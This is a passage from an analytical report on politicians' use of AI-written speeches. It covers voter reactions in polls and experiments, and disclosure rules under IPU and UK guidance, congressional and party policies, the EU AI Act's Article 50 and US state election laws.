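Others object when AI supplies the wording. Ben Obese-Jecty, a British Conservative, told PoliticsHome that politicians need to write speeches from scratch if they want to develop their own style and tone. In osna.fm's *Ethicist Warns*, the German social ethicist Elmar Nass accepts AI for gathering information and improving particular phrases, but objects when it writes whole blocks of text or supplies the line of argument. He wants politicians to argue from their own experience. Nass was speaking after criticism of two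 Christian Democrats, Thuringia's premier Mario Voigt and Germany's digital minister Karsten Wildberger, over speeches and articles reportedly drafted with AI.

Luke Evans, who read a passage by ChatGPT to the House of Commons in 2022, is more worried about content. He told PoliticsHome that he would be concerned if anyone used AI to "outsource either opinions or ideas to a computer". Ben Carr, a Canadian Liberal, came close to the opposite view. He avoids AI because he wants to speak in his own voice, and he thinks a wholly AI-generated speech would be "somewhat problematic". But he told The Canadian Press that members can still represent their communities if they use AI "to generate your thoughts and your views and your perspectives". Taken literally, this would let AI supply a member's opinions as long as the member expressed them in their own voice, though he had just been talking about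 collecting one's thoughts and may have meant organising them.

Evans's line does more to protect authenticity. Politicians can mean a sentence that somebody else wrote, as Grover Cleveland did with his ghostwriter's slogan. But if they take their opinions from a chatbot because they have none of their own, voters won't learn much about their judgement, even if the politicians choose the words themselves.

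This line is also harder to keep, because an LLM can change an opinion while appearing to change only the wording. Mor Naaman, who worked on both the autocomplete experiments and *Reactive Writers*, writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, so that he knows the idea began with him. A politician who did the same would at least have notes to compare the draft with. But Röttger's writers had also written down their reasons first, and most of them left the AI's version unchanged.

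## How do voters react when they learn that AI wrote the words?

People often react well to AI-written text when they don't know that AI wrote it. Röttger and colleagues found that readers gave slightly more money to people whose paragraphs were AI-assisted, and PsyPost reported that voters found AI-generated debate answers more authentic than politicians' real ones. Telling people about the AI removes some of this goodwill, but less than most polls suggest.

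Approval of the practice, ratings of the politician and persuasion are separate outcomes, and learning that AI wrote the words seems to affect approval most and persuasion least. Suppose an MP's speech persuades a woman to support a flood barrier, and the next day she reads that ChatGPT wrote it. She might tell a pollster that politicians shouldn't do this, and she might also think less of the MP. But she could easily still want the barrier, since the reasons for building it haven't changed.

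### What people tell pollsters

The poll question closest to an AI-written speech comes from Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*. In June 2025 Pew asked 5,023 US adults to imagine seven situations in which they learned afterwards that AI had played a part. In one, a political candidate had used AI to help write a speech they liked. Seventy-one percent said they would like the candidate less, 3 percent said more, and 25 percent said their view would not change.

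People reacted less negatively to the other six situations. Fifty-six percent would react badly to learning that AI wrote a news article they had found informative, and 38 percent would like a song less if they learned that AI made it. Even AI deciding whether they got a loan bothered fewer people, at 57 percent.

The wording may explain some of this. Respondents judged the work in the questions about songs and paintings, but they judged the candidate in the question about the speech. Someone could think the speech was just as good as before and still think less of the candidate. The candidate also seems not to have disclosed the use of AI, and some respondents may have objected to that. "Help write" could mean anything from correcting the grammar to composing the whole speech. The answers also don't show how much less people would like the candidate, so the 71 percent could include many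 whose opinion would drop only slightly.

Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) gives a milder result. In May 2026 the polling firm asked 1,000 US adults how they would react if they discovered that a campaign had used AI "to write materials like campaign websites, advertising materials, and scripts for canvassers". About 45 percent said they would be less likely to support the candidate, and more than half of those said "much less likely". Eleven percent said they would be more likely to, and 44 percent said it would make no difference.

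The two questions were too different for the fall from 71 to 45 percent to show that Americans became more relaxed about AI within a year. People can like a candidate less without withdrawing their support, and few think candidates write their own websites.

Verasight also asked whether campaigns should have to disclose using AI to "write, edit, or generate" messages. Almost 74 percent said always, and another 18 percent wanted disclosure in some cases, such as misleading content. Only 45 percent said they would be less likely to support the candidate, so at least 29 percent of respondents want disclosure every time even though AI use wouldn't reduce their support.

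In Britain, the most-quoted poll on politicians and AI wasn't about speeches. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, asked people in Britain and Japan in November 2024 how far they would support two uses of AI in politics. One was "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions", and the other was "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". The scale ran from 1, "Do not support at all", to 5, "Support completely". These were the averages among the 990 British and 2,117 Japanese respondents in the analysis:

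| Use of AI | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Helping parliamentarians decide | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| Deciding in place of politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Almost half of the British respondents chose the lowest rating even for AI that only helped. Davey cites this as evidence that almost half the public opposes MPs using AI "in any capacity", but the question was only about decisions. A voter might welcome AI that helps an MP understand a bill but want the MP to write the speech, or might not care who writes the speech as long as no chatbot influences the vote. Pickering and colleagues also left out anyone who answered "don't know", which probably makes the public look more certain than it is.

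*The Economist* reported with its September 2026 analysis of parliamentary debates that voters resist AI-written speeches. Jutarnji list reprinted the analysis in Croatian as *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026). This fits the American polls, but all of this polling measures what people think of the idea, not how they would treat a particular politician whom they already like or dislike.

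### Letters from a legislator

In 2023, the political scientist Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch published one of the first experiments on AI-written political text. They tested how much people trusted a legislator after reading letters sent in reply to a constituent. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) describes the design. Each participant read four replies and rated how much they agreed that the legislator could be trusted. A person had written one reply with AI support, and AI had written two others, one under close human oversight and one on its own. The fourth was either an ordinary human-written letter or generic boilerplate. Only some participants learned which replies AI had drafted.

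The AI replies earned more trust than the boilerplate, especially when a person had been involved in writing them. Because the models available at the time often produced poor, irrelevant replies, a second experiment compared such replies with relevant AI ones.

The GovLab, a research centre that advises governments on technology, concluded that generative AI increases constituents' trust. That conclusion is fair if the office would otherwise have sent a form letter, as many do. Davey, who worked in a British MP's office for 18 months, writes that constituents often complain about generic replies, even when they sent a campaign group's text. But an office that would otherwise have written a personal letter can't expect the same gain. Kreps and Jakesch cautioned against overstating their results, and a Stanford HAI summary of a talk by Kreps stresses disclosure and having a person accountable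 for the text.

In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions*, Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) asked people to play the part of staff in a legislator's office and answer emails. Some got a complete AI draft to edit, and some got AI suggestions one sentence at a time. Those with complete drafts finished faster, and other people rated their replies as more helpful.

People who write to a legislator want an answer, and a relevant one is useful to them whoever drafted it. People who listen to a speech are more likely to want to know what the politician thinks, so a politician who relies on AI may lose more trust over a speech than over a letter.

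### Campaigns and parties

The best evidence on whether voters actually punish politicians for using AI comes from Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*. They divided campaign uses of AI into three kinds. Campaign operations included routine work such as drafting content. Voter outreach meant finding likely supporters and tailoring messages to them. Deception meant things like faked recordings and impersonation. They then ran three studies in the United States between April and June 2024:

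1. In a survey of 1,199 people, each respondent judged nine examples of AI use, three of each kind. They said whether each one worried them and whether it felt like a violation of norms.
2. In an experiment with 1,985 people, some read about one of the three kinds of AI use and others read nothing.
3. In an experiment with 4,451 people, divided almost equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, some read about Democrats using AI deceptively, some read the same about Republicans, and others read nothing.

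People generally disliked the use of AI in campaigns, and disliked deceptive uses most. Yet in the third study, reading about a party's deceptive use of AI did not significantly lower its favourability, even among the other party's supporters. It did increase support for regulation, including a complete ban on developing AI.

If a party loses little by faking recordings, it probably loses even less when one of its candidates has ChatGPT draft a speech. But a party is much harder to damage than a person. Americans have had decades to form an opinion of the Democrats, and one more piece of bad news is unlikely to change it much, whereas they may know almost nothing about a candidate for the state legislature except one speech and the fact that AI wrote it.

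Two of the same researchers later found a penalty for the organisation responsible. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain to consider a campaign contacting them about an issue they thought important. The versions differed in whether a human campaigner or an AI chatbot would talk to them, and in whether the campaign wanted to inform them or change their minds.

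People in both countries rated the chatbot worse on five of six outcomes. They found it less acceptable and less beneficial, saw it as a greater threat to their freedom to form opinions, were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future, and trusted the organisation less. The exception was their willingness to take part in the conversation. An openly persuasive campaign also did worse than an informative one on nearly every measure, whoever conducted it, so some of people's dislike of AI in politics may be a dislike of campaigning in general.

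A chatbot that canvasses voters is a more extreme case than an AI-written speech, which a politician still delivers in person. In Goffman's terms, the chatbot takes over the role of animator, who speaks the words, as well as much of the author's role, and the voter has no person to argue with. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people expect a human campaigner to have some conviction and to be socially accountable for what they say.

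In 2024, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University showed people political ads with and without the kind of AI disclaimer that some American states require. The disclaimers lowered viewers' opinions of the candidate who made the ad, particularly when it attacked an opponent. But these laws mostly concern generated images and audio, and viewers who see such a disclaimer may reasonably wonder whether the events in the ad took place. Learning that an LLM wrote a speech doesn't raise the same doubt, because the listener still knows that the politician gave it.

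So there is good reason to expect a politician to lose some standing with voters if a speech turns out to be AI-written, but none of these experiments measured that. They tested reactions to letters, chatbots, ads and news about a party. Pew asked about a speech, but a hypothetical one.

### Admitting it and getting caught

"The Transparency Dilemma" (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments with scenarios involving people in other occupations, including professors, managers, analysts and designers. Participants consistently placed less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who did not. In examples that the researchers' university publicised, trust fell by roughly a sixth to a fifth. Trust still fell when disclosure was compulsory and when the researchers varied its wording. But it fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when people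 disclosed it themselves.

*The disclosure dilemma* (2025) found a similar pattern with public health messages. In an experiment with 1,500 people, readers who were told at the start that AI had produced a message found it less credible and retained 17 percent less of the information, but their opinion of the institution behind it did not fall. Readers who learned about the AI only afterwards found the institution much less trustworthy and transparent. Those who were never told didn't suspect AI, because the messages were professional and had no obvious faults.

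In these two studies, people who admitted using AI were judged more harshly than those who hid it successfully, and people who were caught were judged most harshly. Neither study was about politicians, but more people try to catch politicians than professors. A fellow passenger photographed Mike Reader using ChatGPT on a train, and Reddit users circulated the clip of Bill Oliver. A caption in *Jutarnji list* names the Conservative MP who, according to *The Economist*'s analysis, uses AI most. Luke Evans and Jake Auchincloss lost nothing by disclosing that AI wrote their speeches, but they gave those speeches as demonstrations.

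#### What people think "AI-generated" means

In two experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had really written it. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect.

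This happened largely because people took the label to mean that AI had written the whole headline with no human supervision. If voters make the same assumption about speeches, a politician who says "I used AI" after asking for a grammar check may get the same reaction as one who had AI write the whole speech from a one-line prompt.

More precise wording might then help. "An LLM corrected my grammar" at least rules out the worst interpretation, and Kreps and Jakesch found that readers preferred replies in which a person had been involved. But Schilke and Reimann tried various wordings and still found a penalty, so a careful explanation probably reduces the penalty without removing it. Readers of a headline also have no reason to doubt a label's description of who did what, whereas voters might well suspect a politician who says "AI only helped with the grammar" of playing it down, particularly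 if someone else has just exposed the AI use.

### Does the message still persuade?

Labeling a message as AI-written seems to do little to make it less persuasive. In an experiment that PsyPost reported in August 2026, about 1,600 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model had written the message, another was told that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

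The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that effect, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it. This result did not depend on party, age or experience with AI. With only about 530 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of one or two percentage points, but it would have detected one that removed most of the effect.

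This seems to conflict with the findings on headlines and health messages, which people found less accurate or less credible once they knew about the AI. The difference may be how much readers had to take on trust. A headline makes a claim without supporting it, so readers who don't look it up can judge it only by who wrote it. An argument for paying student athletes gives reasons that readers can weigh for themselves, and they may care less where those reasons came from.

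A political speech usually contains both arguments and personal stories. Listeners can follow the MP's argument that a flood barrier would cost less than the next flood, whoever wrote it. But they have to take her word that she sat with a family in their ruined kitchen, and learning that ChatGPT wrote the speech gives them a reason to wonder whether the family exists. If this explanation is right, AI authorship should weaken personal stories much more than arguments. Participants in the label experiment didn't have to judge a personal story and had no reason to care about the author's character.

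The timing of disclosure also matters. The participants saw the label along with the message, while the woman in the public gallery learned about ChatGPT a day later. By then she had already changed her mind about the barrier, and changing it back would take some effort. On the other hand, voters who already think of the MP as someone who reads out chatbot drafts may not listen to her next speech at all. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's study, people were keener to avoid future contact with a campaign that used a chatbot. An experiment that pays people to read the message wouldn't detect that loss of audience.

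### Is it AI they dislike, or not doing the work?

If voters think less of a politician for delivering an AI-written speech, they might be reacting to the AI or to the fact that the politician didn't write the speech. To separate these reactions, an experiment has to include a human speechwriter for comparison.

Suppose researchers show the same speech to three groups and ask them to rate the politician from 0 to 100. Her average rating is 60 in the group told that she wrote it herself, 54 in the group told that her speechwriter wrote it, and 48 in the group told that an LLM wrote it. Using the LLM lowers her rating by 12 points compared with writing the speech herself, but using a speechwriter lowers it by 6, so only the other 6 points are a reaction to AI. Researchers who left out the speechwriter group would wrongly attribute all 12 points to AI.

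Comparing politicians who disclose using an LLM with politicians who don't say who wrote their speech doesn't solve the problem, because listeners make their own assumptions about who writes speeches. If they assume that a cabinet minister has a speechwriter, they will rate a minister who discloses nothing at about 54, and using the LLM will seem to lower that rating by 6 points. If they assume that a backbencher writes her own speeches, they will rate her at about 60, and using the LLM will seem to lower her rating by 12. Voters would then appear to punish backbenchers twice as hard, even though their attitude to AI is the same in both cases.

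Riley and Brown's student survey and Jerry Tarver's remark about thanking the writer suggest that using a speechwriter hurts a politician, but neither shows how much.

The experiments on AI have used quite different comparisons:

| What people judged | What researchers compared AI with | What this can show about delegation |
|---|---|---|
| A legislator's replies to a constituent | A human-written letter, or boilerplate | Something, though readers may not know whether the legislator or an aide wrote the letter |
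| A campaign that contacts voters | A human campaigner | Quite a lot, since a helper does the talking in both cases, but only about conversations |
| An argument about a policy | The same argument with a human expert's name on it | Little, since no politician delivers it |
| A blogger who publishes a post | The same blogger writing unaided | Nothing, since using the LLM also means not writing the post |
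| A party that uses AI deceptively | No information | Nothing |

The comparison with a human campaigner is the most useful of these. Neither the campaigner nor the chatbot is the candidate, so an objection to candidates sending someone else can't explain why people preferred the campaigner. At least in that setting, people dislike the AI itself. It is less certain that they would also prefer a speechwriter's draft to an LLM's, because listeners never talk to the speechwriter or the LLM.

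Pew's 71 percent has no such comparison. A survey could easily ask half of the respondents how they would feel if they learned that a professional speechwriter had helped write the speech they liked. If 20 percent said they would like the candidate less, most of the reaction to AI would be about AI itself. If 60 percent did, most Americans would be objecting to the use of speechwriters, and might have forgotten that presidents have used them openly for decades.

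### Party loyalty

In an experiment by Jungherr and colleagues, neither supporters nor opponents of a party significantly changed their opinion of it when they learned that it used AI. The researchers had broadly expected supporters to excuse the AI use and opponents to condemn it, because partisans tend to explain away bad news about their own side. The opponents may already have disliked the party so much that their opinion could hardly fall further.

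Ideology seems to matter less than people's attitude to AI. Among Pickering and colleagues' British respondents, people further to the right were more supportive of AI helping parliamentarians, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Once the researchers accounted for people's views of AI, support differed by only about 0.4 points on a five-point scale between the two ends of the left–right spectrum. It differed by about 1.4 points between people who completely disagreed that AI is beneficial and those who completely agreed. In Japan, ideology made almost no difference.

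The parties could still turn this into a partisan issue. Tom Tugendhat made an early attempt when he accused Labour MPs of reading out ChatGPT's press releases. A voter who hears about AI use from a politician's opponent will get a less neutral account than people in an experiment do. But Labour and Conservative MPs have both admitted to using AI, so the accusation is risky for either party to make.

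Party loyalty also doesn't protect candidates in a contest within a party. Party members who disliked Rob Ashton's AI-written replies on Reddit could back another New Democrat for leader without compromising their beliefs. Penalties are probably largest in contests like this and in local elections, where voters know little about the candidates and party labels help them less.

### The occasion

People's reactions also depend on what the text is for. In Pew's survey, the share who would react badly ranged from 38 percent for a song to 71 percent for a candidate's speech. That range suggests that reactions don't depend only on people's general attitude to AI, and they may also vary from one kind of speech to another.

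After a shooting at Michigan State University in February 2023, an office at Vanderbilt University emailed students about looking after one another. A line at the bottom credited ChatGPT. The office had disclosed its use of AI voluntarily and accurately, and the email contained nothing false, but students were angry and the office apologised for poor judgement. Students probably would not have reacted that way to an AI-written email about parking permits.

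Going by that case, a mayor consoling neighbours after a fire runs the greatest risk, and a finance minister reading out a budget statement runs very little. Researchers haven't yet compared these occasions using the same politician. That comparison would be more informative than another poll about AI in general, because Davey's practical suggestion depends on the result. She argues that if the public doesn't want MPs to draft speeches with AI, it needs to let them use it elsewhere, such as for replies to mass email campaigns. The public may well accept that trade, given how much better the AI replies did than boilerplate, but pollsters have mostly asked about one use at a time.

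### Imagined reactions and real ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people's reactions to hypothetical situations. Pew's respondents had to imagine a speech they liked, then predict how they would feel about a candidate with no name, party or record. They could judge the candidate only on the use of AI.

Real voters know many other things about a politician, and most will never hear how a speech was written. If a fifth of the voters in a district learn that an LLM wrote their representative's speech, and each of them rates her 10 points lower, her average rating falls by only 2 points. Some of those people would never have voted for her, so even fewer votes are at stake. This probably helps explain the contrast between Pew's 71 percent and the parties that lost no significant favourability, as does the fact that people disapprove of a practice more readily than they change their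 opinion of someone they already know.

Surveys can also understate the reaction. A respondent who reads one neutral sentence about AI doesn't see the ridicule that follows a real exposure like Bill Oliver's. But Oliver had also shown that he hadn't read his speech beforehand, and people might have been almost as scornful if he had read out a human speechwriter's note. His case can't show how voters would react to a politician who read an AI-written speech fluently, understood it, and later admitted that AI had written it.

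Election results could eventually provide better evidence. A researcher could compare the results of members whom a newspaper named as heavy users of AI with those of similar members it didn't name. The comparison would be hard to interpret, because members who rely on AI may differ in other ways that voters notice, such as being less interested in the job.

### Will people get used to it?

Guskin and Schreier (2026) report in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* that 49 percent of US adults told Pew they had used a chatbot, up from 33 percent in 2024. One might expect people who use ChatGPT for their own emails to forgive a politician who does the same.

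Familiarity probably helps a little. Schilke and Reimann found that the trust penalty was smaller, but did not disappear, among people who felt positive about technology and thought AI was accurate. Pickering and colleagues' respondents were more supportive if they knew how AI could help them. But the spread of AI use alone would reduce disapproval only slowly. If, for example, 80 percent of people who have never used a chatbot would think less of a politician for an AI-written speech, but only 60 percent of those who have used one would, then an increase in users from a third of the public to 49 percent would lower overall disapproval from about 73 percent to 70 percent.

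People can also use AI regularly and still distrust it. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* (October 2026) found that half of Britons use AI every week, yet many worry about it, especially its effects on privacy and trust. Using a chatbot may even make people judge AI-written speeches more harshly, because anyone who has had one write a speech in ten seconds knows how little work it takes.

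Politicians also can't assume that voters who grow up with AI will be more tolerant of it. In Pew's survey, 66 percent of adults under 30 said they would like a painting less if they learned that AI had made it, compared with 36 percent of people aged 65 and over. For songs, the figures were 53 and 26 percent. Young people may feel differently about speeches, though. In Japan, younger respondents were more willing to let AI help parliamentarians.

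Voters could still come to expect politicians to use LLMs, as Americans came to expect presidents to use speechwriters, and perhaps much faster. Pew could measure this by repeating its 2025 question word for word to half of respondents and replacing the AI with a human speechwriter for the other half.

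## What must politicians disclose about their use of AI?

As of December 2026, politicians in most places don't have to disclose that AI wrote a speech they read out. Several official bodies recommend disclosure, but nobody punishes a politician who ignores their advice. The US Congress's internal rules on AI have little to do with authorship. Many American states restrict deceptive AI content in elections, but these restrictions rarely cover a speech the politician actually gave. The European Union comes closest to a general duty to disclose, because its AI Act now requires labels on some AI-generated text about matters of public interest. But politicians can usually avoid the label by having someone check the text properly and take responsibility for it.

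### Advice from the IPU and the British government

In December 2024 the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, published guidelines for using AI responsibly (IPU, 2024). Their page on transparency advises parliaments that use generative AI to "label AI-assisted documents, specifying the tool and version used". Taken literally, this would mean labelling a motion even if an LLM had only corrected its grammar. The IPU's short summary for members, *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments*, is vaguer. It lists clear communication about when and how AI is being used as an essential principle for MPs to support, but gives no advice on labelling a speech. The name and version of a chatbot can easily be printed on a motion, but a speaker would have to read them out. The guidelines are advisory, so a parliament that ignores them faces no penalty.

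British advice has a similar status. Suvanto and colleagues quote a 2024 government framework, which recommended that all government employees "clearly signpost" their use of generative AI to create content, and label the content where possible. The government expanded this framework into an AI Playbook in February 2025. The 2024 advice covered the civil servants who draft ministers' written statements, yet Suvanto and colleagues found no disclosure in any of the statements they searched. The advice did not cover backbenchers and their staff, who are not government employees. The only other guidance Suvanto and colleagues cite for them is the IPU's, so Luke Evans was apparently volunteering the information when he told the House of Commons in 2022 that ChatGPT had written his passage.

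### Rules in Congress and political parties

The first AI guidance for Congress came out of a private meeting that a US House of Representatives committee held in 2024 with House officials, outside experts and about 150 chiefs of staff. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, both chambers now let members and staff use approved chatbots for official work. The House restricts what staff may put into a chatbot and which tasks they may leave to it. For example, they may not use AI to finalise legislation. The newspaper mentions no duty in either chamber to tell the public about AI-written text, so an aide can apparently have a chatbot write a floor speech without anyone disclosing it.

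In theory, a staffer who breaks the rules could lose access to AI tools, lose their job, or face a fine or prison. But enforcement depends largely on staff reporting their colleagues or themselves, and most of those interviewed said they didn't know the rules. One former senior House aide said his office "just had a free-for-all."

Both chambers of Congress encourage each office to write its own AI policy, and a House office is supposed to have one before it gets Microsoft's Copilot. Some offices restrict AI use instead of disclosing it. Senator Elissa Slotkin bans AI-generated floor speeches, and Sydney Broome, press secretary to Representative Cleo Fields, has a personal rule against using AI for anything in his name. Many state legislatures have no AI rules at all. Amber Hulse, a South Dakota state senator with no full-time staff, uses AI for speeches and says she has started to recognise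 other members' AI-written speeches when she hears them.

Canada's federal parties mostly let their members decide what to disclose about their use of AI. The Canadian Press reported in September 2026 that the Conservatives had no specific rules on AI-generated speeches, although Sandra Cobena said the party expected everyone to use AI responsibly. Green Party rules prevent the leader or anyone else from dictating how MPs do their jobs. The New Democrats are developing a policy for MPs' offices with the union that represents their parliamentary staff, so it may deal with working conditions as much as with what voters should know. The Liberals who spoke to reporters gave only personal opinions. Anthony Housefather, for example, would prefer MPs not to use AI-generated text but has no issue with it.

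Suvanto and colleagues' review of guidelines includes none from a Swedish party. When Ebba Busch apologised in 2025 for quoting words that an AI tool had made up, she promised that her team would work differently, but not that it would disclose its use of AI. But Swedish politicians, unlike Canadian ones, are subject to EU law.

### The EU's rule on AI-generated text

The current wording of Article 50 of the AI Act appears in the European Commission's *Article 50*. Anyone who uses an AI system to generate or alter text must disclose that they did so if the text is published to inform people about "matters of public interest". They don't have to disclose this if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

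This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, although an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed some other parts of the Act, according to the law firm Cooley. The only grace period under Article 50 was for companies that provide AI systems. These companies must also mark AI output in a form that software can detect, and for systems already on the market that separate duty began on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Such marks may eventually make it easier to check a politician's text, but they don't replace the politician's own disclosure, which readers must be able to notice without special tools.

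The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the main terms. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

The duty falls on the "deployer", meaning a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A salaried politician who writes about politics presumably qualifies, but it is less clear whether an unpaid candidate for a village council does. When employees use AI on behalf of an organisation, the organisation is the deployer. People who receive AI-generated text but have no control over how someone else used the AI are not deployers. A backbencher who reads out talking points that party headquarters generated with AI would therefore probably have nothing to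 disclose under this rule, though headquarters might.

The Commission defines matters of public interest broadly, including politics and democratic processes, and counts communicating opinions as informing the public. Most political writing will meet both conditions, so a politician's duty to disclose usually depends on whether the text is published and whether anyone has reviewed it.

Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the text's substance and, at a minimum, checks its facts. Correcting the spelling or approving the text after a quick look isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if someone uses AI to make a substantive change after the review. A minister who asks an LLM to "tighten" an approved press release would need to have it reviewed again. The person with editorial responsibility must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication,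 and the public should be able to easily find out who that is.

This is close to the stricter view of adoption, on which politicians adopt only words they have read and understood. It requires more in one respect, because a new member could read every line of an LLM's draft on a technical bill and agree with it, yet not know enough to check it.

National market surveillance authorities, which regulate products, do most of the enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For EU institutions, the maximum is €750,000. Fines must be proportionate, so a party that forgot to label one press release would presumably pay far less than the maximum.

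#### A speech, its transcript and a press release

The Commission's examples of text don't include a politician's speech, transcript or press release, so any application to them is somewhat uncertain. One such case would be a speech about hospital closures that a member of the Swedish parliament has an LLM write and then delivers without checking.

A politician giving a speech written by AI probably doesn't have to disclose anything while she is speaking. The EU AI Act's rule on text doesn't seem to apply, because the European Commission describes text as characters that people can read, and published text as text that a fairly large number of potential readers can access, whereas her audience is listening to a person. The Act's rule on deepfakes doesn't apply either, since her face and voice are real. (An AI-generated video of someone resembling her giving the same speech would need a label.)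 One could argue that the rule on text should cover speeches because the guidelines allow audible labels on text, although those labels may simply be meant for blind readers.

The transcript is a harder case. Once the parliament publishes it, anyone can read the politician's words as text. The parliament isn't the deployer, because it had no control over her use of AI, and the Commission only encourages such publishers to keep any label the deployer has added. She is the deployer, and Article 50 doesn't expressly limit the duty to deployers who publish the text themselves. She therefore probably owes readers a disclosure, but parliamentary staff produce the record, and it may have no place for one.

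If she had checked the speech carefully, she would have met the first condition of the exception. Who would meet the second is less clear, because it's uncertain who holds ultimate legal responsibility for her words. The parliament controls its official record, and members of many European parliaments have legal immunity for what they say in the chamber. This uncertainty mostly disappears if she posts the speech on her own website, where she is clearly the publisher.

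The rule is easiest to apply to a press release. If her party uses AI to generate one about the closures and posts it online, the release needs a label unless, for example, a press officer who knows health policy checks the claims and the party takes responsibility for publishing them. Under the guidelines, AI-generated public safety warnings also need no label if an official approves them before release. If the press officer only fixed a typing error, the party would have to disclose the use of AI at the start of the release.

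Busch gave her speech with the false quotation more than a year before the rule applied. If her team published the same text today without checking it, they would probably have to disclose the AI-generated part. Checking it would remove the need for a label, but they would also discover that the quotation was false. Because politicians can avoid disclosure by checking the text, readers can't conclude from a missing label that a politician wrote without AI.

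### Why American state laws rarely apply

Gueorguieva and colleagues list 26 American states that passed laws on AI content in elections between 2019 and 2025. Texas and Minnesota prohibit certain content, while the others require disclosure. The laws apply to candidates, campaign workers and the general public, but many apply only just before an election, most often in the last 90 days. The penalties vary widely. Wisconsin's penalty is up to $1,000 per violation, Mississippi's includes up to five years in prison, and New York lets candidates sue for damages. States cannot enforce everything they have enacted. In 2024, for example, a federal judge blocked most of California's law on free-speech grounds.

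Most of these laws target "materially deceptive" content. Under Oregon's, which is typical, the test is whether a reasonable person would come away from an image or recording with a materially different impression than from the "unaltered, original version". A recording of a candidate reading an AI-written speech is the unaltered original. Viewers may wrongly believe that the candidate wrote the words, but the recording accurately shows what the candidate said, even if the LLM put a false statistic in the speech.

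The answer could change if the campaign also used AI to produce the audio or video. Suppose a candidate speaks no Spanish, but the campaign releases the speech in Spanish using a clone of the candidate's voice. Voters could wrongly believe that the candidate gave the speech in Spanish and can speak the language, so a law like Oregon's might well apply.

At least nine of the 26 laws are not explicitly limited to deception. Wisconsin's applies to communications that give information about political or social issues and are meant to influence an election. A campaign video of a candidate reading an AI-written script fits that description better than a speech in the legislature would, but it is doubtful that the law would apply if AI had supplied only the script. Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that there has been too little litigation to establish which uses of AI these laws cover.

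### What American campaigns disclosed

In November 2026 Gueorguieva and colleagues published a study of how much AI-generated content campaigns produce and whether the state laws make a difference. They identified 12,977 candidates who ran for Congress, governor, state attorney general, state legislature or mayor between 2023 and 2025, and collected what they could find from the candidates' websites, X posts and campaign emails, a total of 29,996 text samples and 104,562 images. They used Pangram to check the text for AI generation and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to check the images.

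The researchers call their main measure "magnitude". For a candidate's text, it is

M = Σ wᵢ sᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the length of sample i in tokens and sᵢ is Pangram's score for it, from 0 for no AI assistance to 1 for fully AI-generated. A candidate with a 900-token policy page that scores 0 and a 100-token post that scores 1 has a magnitude of 0.1. Each image scores either 0 or 1. The researchers average the image scores and combine that average with the text result, weighting each by the number of images or text samples. They also calculate magnitude separately for websites, X and emails, which they call "modality".

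Pangram flagged 8.2 percent of the text samples from X, 7.5 percent of those from websites and 3.7 percent of those from emails. Incumbents had an average magnitude about 20 percent lower than challengers. The averages also rose over time in the best-covered races:

| Race | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State house | 0.055 | 0.057 | 0.076 |
| State senate | 0.024 | 0.055 | 0.089 |
| US House | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.135 |
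| Mayor | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.062 |

The increase from 2024 to 2025 was statistically significant for all three legislative races. Mayoral races had a significant increase a year earlier. But the candidates were different each year. The 2025 figure for the US House comes from special elections with 12 candidates, compared with 870 in 2024, and only two states held regular legislative elections in 2025, so some of the rise may be due to which places were voting.

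The figures for images are also much less reliable than those for text. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 170 AI-generated images and 170 others from an earlier study. It wrongly flagged about 18 of the others, or just over 10 percent. It flagged 6.1 percent of the images in the campaign material, and a large share of those could be false alarms.

The lack of disclosure is a clearer result. The researchers searched the website text for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and read the passages they found. Only one website disclosed that it contained AI-generated content, and it didn't specify which content. They also checked 505 posts on X with images the model had flagged, and found no disclosure by the candidate or the platform.

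In campaign finance reports, 129 candidates in the dataset disclosed spending money on AI tools, mostly for outreach and logistics. The detectors found no AI-generated content from about half of these candidates. Reported spending is therefore a poor guide to whether AI wrote a candidate's words, especially since a campaign can use a free chatbot and have nothing to report.

#### Did the state laws make a difference?

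The researchers compared candidates who ran after their state's law took effect with earlier candidates in the same state and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. They adjusted for factors such as party, funding and incumbency. Candidates under these laws did not produce measurably less AI-generated content. The estimated difference was −0.018, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.059 to 0.023. Average magnitudes were only about 0.06 in 2024, so the study can't rule out a large reduction or a sizeable increase.

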